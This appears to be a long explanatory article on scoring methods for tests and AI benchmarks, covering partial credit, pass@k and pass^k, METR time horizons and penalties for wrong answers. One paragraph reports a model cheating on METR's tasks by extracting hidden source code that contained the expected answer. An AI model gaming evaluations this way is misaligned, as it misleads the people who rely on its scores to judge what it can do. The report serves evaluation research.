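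The model doesn't reorder people who have all answered the same questions, because everyone with the same total gets the same ability estimate. It is most useful when people have answered different questions, or when an examiner wants to know how far apart they are.

Researchers have also applied the partial credit model to elimination scoring, as in *Measures of partial knowledge and unexpected responses in multiple-choice tests*, since each wrong option crossed out can count as a step. Retries fit less well because, in the model, a person reaches a later step by succeeding at the earlier ones, but a second attempt happens only after a failure. For this reason, *answer until correct* (2015) calls its version for retries the "Failure model", though much of the arithmetic is the same.

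Later steps in a question often depend on earlier ones, so one early slip can make every later answer wrong. Examiners in mathematics and science handle this with "error carried forward", which means marking each later part as if the pupil's earlier answer had been correct. Suppose a question asks for the price of a £100 coat after a 20% discount, then the price with 10% tax added, then the cost of five such coats. The right answers are £80, £88 and £440. A pupil who takes off 10% by mistake but does the rest correctly will write £90, £99 and £495. All three answers are wrong, but the pupil gets two marks out of three.

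Marking software can do this by recalculating each later answer from the pupil's earlier ones, though it can't determine why the pupil made the mistake. Examiners may withhold the marks if the error changes the later parts too much, for example by making them trivial.

Scratch cards offer another solution to the problem. In Slepkov's physics exams, students answering linked questions uncovered the right answer to one part before using it in the next. A student who failed to find the current in a circuit could still show that they knew how to calculate the power. Slepkov points out that retry credit goes only to students who end up with the right answer, whereas ordinary partial credit can go to a solution that is useless as a whole even though its parts look sound.

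### Is the extra precision worth it?

In 1968 Lord and Novick sensibly argued that any new way of answering questions should add more information about ability than error, and that the gain should be "worth the effort". Researchers kept returning to the issue, and in 1975 Hakstian and Kansup compared ways of assessing partial knowledge.

The best scoring method seems to depend on the test. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) tried seven methods on tests in four subjects and found that none was best on all of them. More able examinees were on average better judges of what they knew, so they could gain more from the new methods. That may help separate strong examinees from weak ones, but it also means the score partly measures self-knowledge.

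In 1978, Poizner and colleagues considered the work of marking probability scoring by hand almost prohibitive. Computers have since removed most of that work, but the extra demand on examinees remains. Students in Leuven strongly agreed that elimination took them longer, and an examiner could use that time for more questions instead.

The scoping review by Kanzow and colleagues deliberately left out elimination, confidence weighting and answer-until-correct, so it doesn't settle the matter. Its recommendation of number-right scoring applies only to tests where people choose one answer once. It did include a 2007 rule called "fair penalty" which, despite its name, gives partial credit for wrong answers. On a five-option question, a wrong answer earns 0.8 points. Blind guessing then averages 84%, and someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest can expect 92%.

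### Ranking people and describing machines

Most of these studies judge a scoring method by how finely and consistently it ranks people. A general rise in scores does little harm for that purpose. If scratch cards raise a class average by ten points, the teacher can raise the pass mark. But people who read a headline score for an AI system usually take it as a measure of what the system can do. If a model's first answers are right 72% of the time but its reported score is 82%, readers who take that score as the share of questions it gets right will be wrong by ten points, even if the score ranks models perfectly.

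Some reasons for being generous to students don't apply to machines either. Error carried forward is fair to a pupil, who would otherwise lose three marks for one slip. But a shop that uses a model to price five coats needs the answer to be £440, and the model's correct handling of tax doesn't help the shop if the total is wrong. Carried-forward marks would still help the model's developer, because they show which step to fix.

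Extra precision is also a weaker reason to give partial credit on many AI benchmarks. Examiners can't keep students for hours longer, but an evaluator can usually give a model more short questions, or repeat the same ones, at modest cost. Partial credit is more useful when a benchmark has only a few dozen tasks and each takes hours to run, because the evaluator then needs to learn as much as possible from each one.

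The floor score works the same way for language models as for human examinees. Slepkov calculated that blind guessing would average 30% on the midterm, where a correct second choice earned half credit, although only 20% of first guesses would be right. A program guessing at random would get the same 30%. Evaluations of models can also adopt the remedy used by Maurer and Kropp, who reported the score on first attempts alongside the score with retries, so readers could see how many points the retries added.

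## Experiments on models: right once or right always

When researchers score one set of model answers under several rules, any difference between the scores comes from the rules. Google DeepMind did this with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 easy questions that it released on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on it. The top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right in a single attempt. But the questions also came in groups of four related ones, and when a model had to answer every question in a group correctly four times, the same five passed an average of only 85.8% of the groups.

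### Humanity's First Exam

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them at the front of a picture. The models answered every question six times, without web search or code.

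Family pass^4 gives credit for a family of four questions only if all 16 answers, four per question, are right. Faisal describes the lenient counterpart, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.4% on the strict measure, family pass^4. On that strict measure, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Yet the weakest model still scored above 98% on the lenient measure, family pass@4. The lenient measure therefore nearly hides a gap of about 74 points between the best and worst models.

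Family pass^4 combines two kinds of failure. A model might give different answers to the same question, or it might always get three versions right and always miss the fourth. The second model fails the family even though it is consistent from run to run.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. That is true in principle, but errors compounded much less in the exam itself. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few families, where it got an average of four or five answers wrong.

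Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on questions with pictures than on questions with text and symbols.

Google DeepMind chose the questions in a way that makes the gap look wider than it would be on a random set of easy questions. It kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If each model had a 1% error rate on a question, the question had an 18% chance of being kept. With a 10% error rate, the chance was 88%. The researchers also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

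So the 85.8% figure doesn't measure how reliable leading models are on everyday questions in general. If a broader test also had, for each family in the exam, four families that every model always solves, GPT-6.2 Astra's gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 would fall from 7.6 points to 1.5. The gap is still real despite the filter, because the newest models were not on the panel that chose the questions and still failed some of them inconsistently.

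People would not get a perfect score on the exam either. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, according to Faisal. Someone with that accuracy and random errors would answer every question correctly in only 21% of the families. Real people's errors probably cluster too, which would raise their score. Even so, a model can score below 100% on the strict measure and still be more dependable than a person.

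Small differences between models on the strict measure may also be luck. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points. Rojas reports that the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole families, which is the right unit because the four questions in a family are so similar. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of the questions private to stop developers from training on them.

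### Agents that have to succeed every time

*τ-bench*, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, which measures how often a model completes a task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

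Evaluators still use *τ-bench*, although its airline tasks needed repairs. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* lists results for the original airline test, a cleaned-up version, and GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. It finds a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely visible gains on open-ended tasks.

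Princeton's overall reliability measure includes more than repeated success. For example, it covers how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which has improved noticeably in recent models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next but carry them out in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, which matters for budgeting.

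### How far repeated sampling goes

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took the opposite approach and measured the share of problems a model could solve at least once in up to 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this share coverage, which is another name for pass@k. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

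Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but coverage across the test rises more gradually because problems differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Its coverage is 19% with 10 attempts, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a quarter of the problems.

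Someone who can't check the answers can't benefit from much of that coverage. On mathematics problems, where there were no software tests to run, the researchers tried selecting answers by majority voting and with reward models, which are trained to rate answers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, a small Llama model's coverage rose to over 95%, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from about 40% to 41%.

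The models in that study are old, and newer ones solve many of the same problems on the first attempt, but the comparison still shows how misleading a large k can be. A headline score of 95% would have been more than double the score a user without an answer key could get from the same samples.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers also use pass@k, with a large k, to study what training does to a model. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful answers more likely, usually raises pass@1 on the kind of task it covers. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. To find out, they compare the trained model with its base model, the version from before this training. If the base model finds a right answer at least once in several hundred attempts, it arguably had the ability already.

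Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

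A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | about 100% |
| Trained model | 80% | 80% |

Almost any user would prefer the trained model. But it can no longer solve two of the problems, and pass@1 alone would not show this.

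One objection is that the base models may have been guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these experiments, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to hard problems and usually found at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses also can't explain their results on programming.

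*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addressed the same problem by changing the scoring rule. It counted an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning, as judged by another model, were right. Under this stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large k. That result depends on how well the judge can spot bad reasoning, but it shows that whether reinforcement learning appears to help can depend on how success is defined.

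The amount of training may matter too. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model beat its base model over a wide range of k and solved some tasks on which the base model failed every time.

The newest evidence comes from agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) varied the number of attempts an agent could make and the number of rounds it could interact with its tools. The trained agent's lead over the base model widened as the number of attempts grew. Zhai also used matched data to train a model to imitate example solutions, which reduced the range of tasks it could solve. Zhai therefore attributes the trained agent's gains to its own exploration during training rather than to the data it saw.

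*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found a lasting lead. Its main experiments used two versions of the Qwen3 model and one training algorithm. Further experiments covered two other algorithms, two other base models and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The trained models stayed ahead as k grew in the experiments on other algorithms and base models. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

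The findings on mathematics and on agents can both be right, because an agent's task often has many steps in sequence. Suppose a task needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 60%, the model completes the task 7.8% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
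|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100% | 100% |

Training only made each step more frequent, and the base model would catch up with a million attempts. Over the range of k that a researcher could practically test, however, the trained model's lead grows from 8 points to 99, and it seems to have gained a new ability. A widening lead at k = 100 or 1,000 therefore doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability altogether.

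Repeated attempts cannot prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If it fails all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be around 1%. How rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability depends on the purpose. One success in 100,000 attempts is useless to someone choosing a model to use, but it may matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know where a skill came from, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a success that happens at least once during training.

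The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning often just makes existing solutions to short problems more frequent, and sometimes makes rarer ones even less frequent. On longer tasks, the trained model can combine skills that the base model almost never combines, which is a new ability for practical purposes.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, summarizes a model's abilities as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times in five. Both come from the same runs, so the gap between them shows how much the choice of threshold changes the result.

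METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × log(h / t)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert takes, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so P is 50%. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the two horizons are far apart when β is small.

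OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts. These figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the same curve can be extended to stricter thresholds.

| Chance of success | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
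| 90% | about 9 minutes | extended from the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | extended from the curve |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, no model could reach 99% at any length. The last two rows show how steeply the horizon falls as the threshold rises, but they aren't reliable estimates of what GPT-5 could do.

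The threshold also affects how fast progress appears. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer than o3's 20 minutes. METR says that the long-run trends at the two thresholds are very similar, so a single release is weak evidence of a difference.

Neither horizon shows whether a model always solves the same tasks or has a similar chance on each one. METR found that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded roughly half the time overall. Over six runs, it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its pass@6 was about 67% and its pass^6 about 33%.

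### The latest horizons

In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The first was nearly 14 times the second, compared with five to six times for GPT-5. Quoting only the 50% horizon could suggest that the model did more than a day's work on its own, even though it would fail half the tasks of that length.

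Some of that difference may have come from how METR fitted its curves. METR corrected a mistake in the fitting in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of these were guessed rather than measured.

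The problem has grown since then. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. An 80% horizon is easier to measure because it falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data.

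But a small difference in success rate can greatly change the 80% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that succeeds on 79% of the tasks in that range would have an 80% horizon of under 2 minutes, while one that succeeds on 81% could have a horizon of about half an hour. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this range. Fithian also points out that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

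The human times add more uncertainty. METR bases most of them on people who finished the task, leaving out those who gave up or failed. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that including the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of progress is much more robust, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

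How evaluators handle cheating can affect a score as much as the threshold does. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes would raise the score under any threshold, even though the model would be no better at the work.

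A strict success threshold also doesn't make a benchmark's tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's 80% horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sets of figures use an 80% success rate, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Part of the difference could come from the extrapolation and part from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company is usually messier.

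## Experiments on models: penalties for wrong answers

Training can make language models more or less likely to answer when they are unsure. If wrong answers are penalized, a model's score could therefore reflect this tendency as well as its knowledge, as happens with students. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by scoring models with and without penalties, and by telling models the penalty for a wrong answer.

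### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One question asks which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted.

The researchers wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against made-up answers. With this safeguard, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It submits the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

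Each model answered questions with and without this check, and with the scoring rule either unstated or stated in the question. The stated rules corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The table gives the average score per question for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty of 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
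| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With the rule unstated, the check lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 and raises its penalized score from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalized score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5 must have got about 44% of the questions wrong without the check and 14% with it. Losing 7 points of right answers to remove 30 points of wrong ones is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty has to be more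 than about half the credit. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero was only 1 or 2 points, and it came from a different check. Abstaining can't help when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the researchers had the model pick whichever of its two answers it judged better, which is best-of-n with n = 2.

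At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone can't show whether the models misjudged their chances or judged them well and answered anyway.

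### What the models left blank

In the same paper, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini only when the scoring rule was unstated. When the question told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, rule unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rule unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
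| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Both differences in accuracy are statistically significant. So o4-mini's original lead came from its readiness to guess, not from knowing more.

Lord assumed that people leave blank only the questions they would have guessed at random, and these figures allow a rough version of the test that educators applied to that assumption. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions, which added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously left blank, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Its answers to the former blanks were therefore not all random guesses, but it was quite good at choosing which questions to leave.

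Claude Opus 4.5 could have correctly answered more of the questions it left blank. It skipped about a third of the questions when the scoring rule was unstated, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when it was told to guess. If it then answered nearly every question, it got about 27% of the previously skipped ones right. That is well below the 50% needed to justify answering when an error loses a point, so leaving those questions blank lowered its accuracy but was sensible under the penalty.

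How often a model abstains can also change between runs. GPT-5-mini left 52% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 22% right in the figures Kalai and colleagues quoted in 2025 from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. In the later run, it left 63% unanswered and got 16% right. The settings may have differed, but the 6-point drop in accuracy is larger than the gap between the two models in either run.

### AA-Omniscience

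The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has made a penalty part of a public leaderboard. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models work from memory, without search tools. A grading model sorts each response into right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and the index is

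100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model that answers every question and gets half right and half wrong scores 0. Partly right answers count the same as blanks. Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the prompt doesn't give this threshold. It discloses the scoring rule only partly, by telling the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

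Three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues report each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The share of all questions a model got wrong can be calculated from that rate and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | about 0 |
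| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus led the index although Grok 4 and GPT-5 got more questions right. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, ranked above GPT-5 with less than half its accuracy.

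A system that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 37. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could take off half a point for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold to about 33%. Of the models they tested, the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

The gap between the two rankings has persisted as models have improved. The second row below comes from VentureBeat, and the others from Artificial Analysis.

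| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) |
| Winter 2025–26 | Gemini 3 Pro (54%) | Gemini 3 Pro (13) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) |

Accuracy and the index had different leaders in four of the five cases, though the gap was sometimes small. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on the index, 13 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, it had Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap too small to separate them. The penalty changes the order of the best models, but no accuracy leader has dropped out of the top three this year.

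The last row isn't comparable with the earlier ones because, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Claude would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Gemini leads at any larger penalty.

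The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. It is a very small model that presumably couldn't answer many of the questions and declined almost all of those.

Artificial Analysis doesn't use the penalized score in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, for another 5%. Under this mixture, getting more questions right can lower a model's total, which can't happen with a plain penalty. Suppose a model gets 2,040 of the 3,000 questions right and 660 wrong and leaves 300 unanswered, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's record. It earns 8.36 of the 15 available points. If it then got 100 of the 300 right as well, it would still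 have 660 errors, but they would make up 77% instead of 69% of the questions it hadn't got right, and its total would fall to 8.30.

### Retrieval systems that should decline

Companies often connect a model to a collection of documents and expect it to answer from those documents or say that it can't. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three such commercial products, and a model with no documents, on 1,000 SimpleQA questions with verified answers. Each system answered every question three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but the systems weren't told about the penalty. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

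The collection turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers used these as "canaries" and deducted 4 points for any answer, even a correct one, because the system must have relied on the model's memory instead of the documents. The last column of the table shows the results without this rule, calculated from the published figures.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Score with penalty of 4 | Without the canary rule |
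|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Model with no documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.93 | −1.93 |

Gemini ranks first on accuracy, but OpenAI ranks first when wrong answers are penalized. The canary rule accounts for most of OpenAI's lead, which shrinks from 7 points to about 2 without it. In do Rosario and colleagues' results, OpenAI leads at every penalty from 1 to 9, but without the canary rule Gemini would lead at penalties below about 2. Even with the rule, OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

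There is good reason to penalize answers to canaries heavily. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials and got 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 38%, compared with 3% over the whole test. Its memory happened to cover many of these public facts, but would be less likely to cover a company's private records. Still, readers need to know that a score that penalizes correct answers measures adherence to the documents as well as correctness.

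CustomGPT.ai's product was probably too cautious for this penalty. It declined on about 333 of 3,000 trials, and only 45 of those were canaries. When it answered, it was right 97.5% of the time. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were questions it left blank after retrieving text that contained the answer.

The model with no documents had the opposite fault. It got more than half the questions wrong and abstained on only 16%, so it would have scored far better by abstaining on every question.

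### Do models respond to stated stakes?

The models in these retrieval tests were not told about the penalty, so they could not adapt to it. When researchers do state the penalty, the results vary widely. The worst come from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical examination questions and graduate-level science. The prompt included a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, permission to abstain and an instruction to maximize the expected score. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and the share of wrong answers barely changed. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A model may reasonably be that confident in school mathematics, but hardly in graduate-level science.

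This conflicts with the SimpleQA experiment, where models abstained more as the stakes rose. The type of question may explain part of the difference. Models may detect a gap in their knowledge, such as an obscure date, more easily than a flaw in an argument they have just produced.

Prompt wording also affects whether models abstain when told to. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 four-option questions, with instructions to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%, and the one chosen for the main experiment produced 100%. Gemma could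 clearly follow the rule, but whether it did depended on differences in phrasing that a human examinee would hardly notice.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, reviews other cases where the offer to abstain mattered more than the stakes:

- GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the threshold was only 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.
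- An explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions.
- Adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false items inflated abstention.
- One experiment found models far more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although the two can create exactly the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues saw no such difference in a small check of their own.

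In one experiment covered by the review, models made better choices when researchers had them answer first, then estimate their confidence, and then work out the expected value of submitting the answer. This suggests that the models have usable information about their chances of being right, and that they fail partly because they combine the steps poorly.

A developer can also enforce the threshold with a fixed procedure. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models answer 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models listed the facts they needed for each question, rated their confidence in each fact, and answered only if the average was at least 90%. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this cut wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 87% to about 79%. Şenol classes roughly two thirds of the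 abstentions as lost value. Because the procedure lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided, it raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points, where a right answer earns 1. A true 90% threshold would suit a penalty of 9, so the models' stated confidence was far from a real probability.

### Penalties and temperament

Budescu and Bar-Hillel objected to penalties in human examinations because they reward the right attitude to gambling as well as knowledge. The SimpleQA results show something similar in models. With an unstated penalty of 1 and no check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.07, GPT-5 0.05 and Grok 4 0.02. With the same penalty stated in the question, the ranking reversed, and Grok scored 0.22, GPT-5 0.18 and Claude 0.14. Luck may have contributed to the small gaps in the first set of scores, but the 0.08 gap between Grok and Claude in the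 second is too large for that on 4,326 questions.

Plain accuracy has the same problem when the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule. GPT-5 led Claude by 12 points when neither had instructions about guessing, and by 4 points when both were told to guess. About two thirds of the original lead came from Claude leaving questions blank. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison of models, so the figures are better evidence that a model's tendency to guess affects its score than of which developer's model guesses more.

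Training can produce this tendency directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model's answers were right 70% of the time, so at a penalty of 2.34 answering would earn the same average reward as saying "I don't know". With a penalty a quarter above that break-even level, the model improved fast enough for answering to earn a positive average reward, and it still answered 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it would have needed to be right 90% of the time for answering to break even. It reached about 80% in one run and 77% in another, and then stopped answering altogether.

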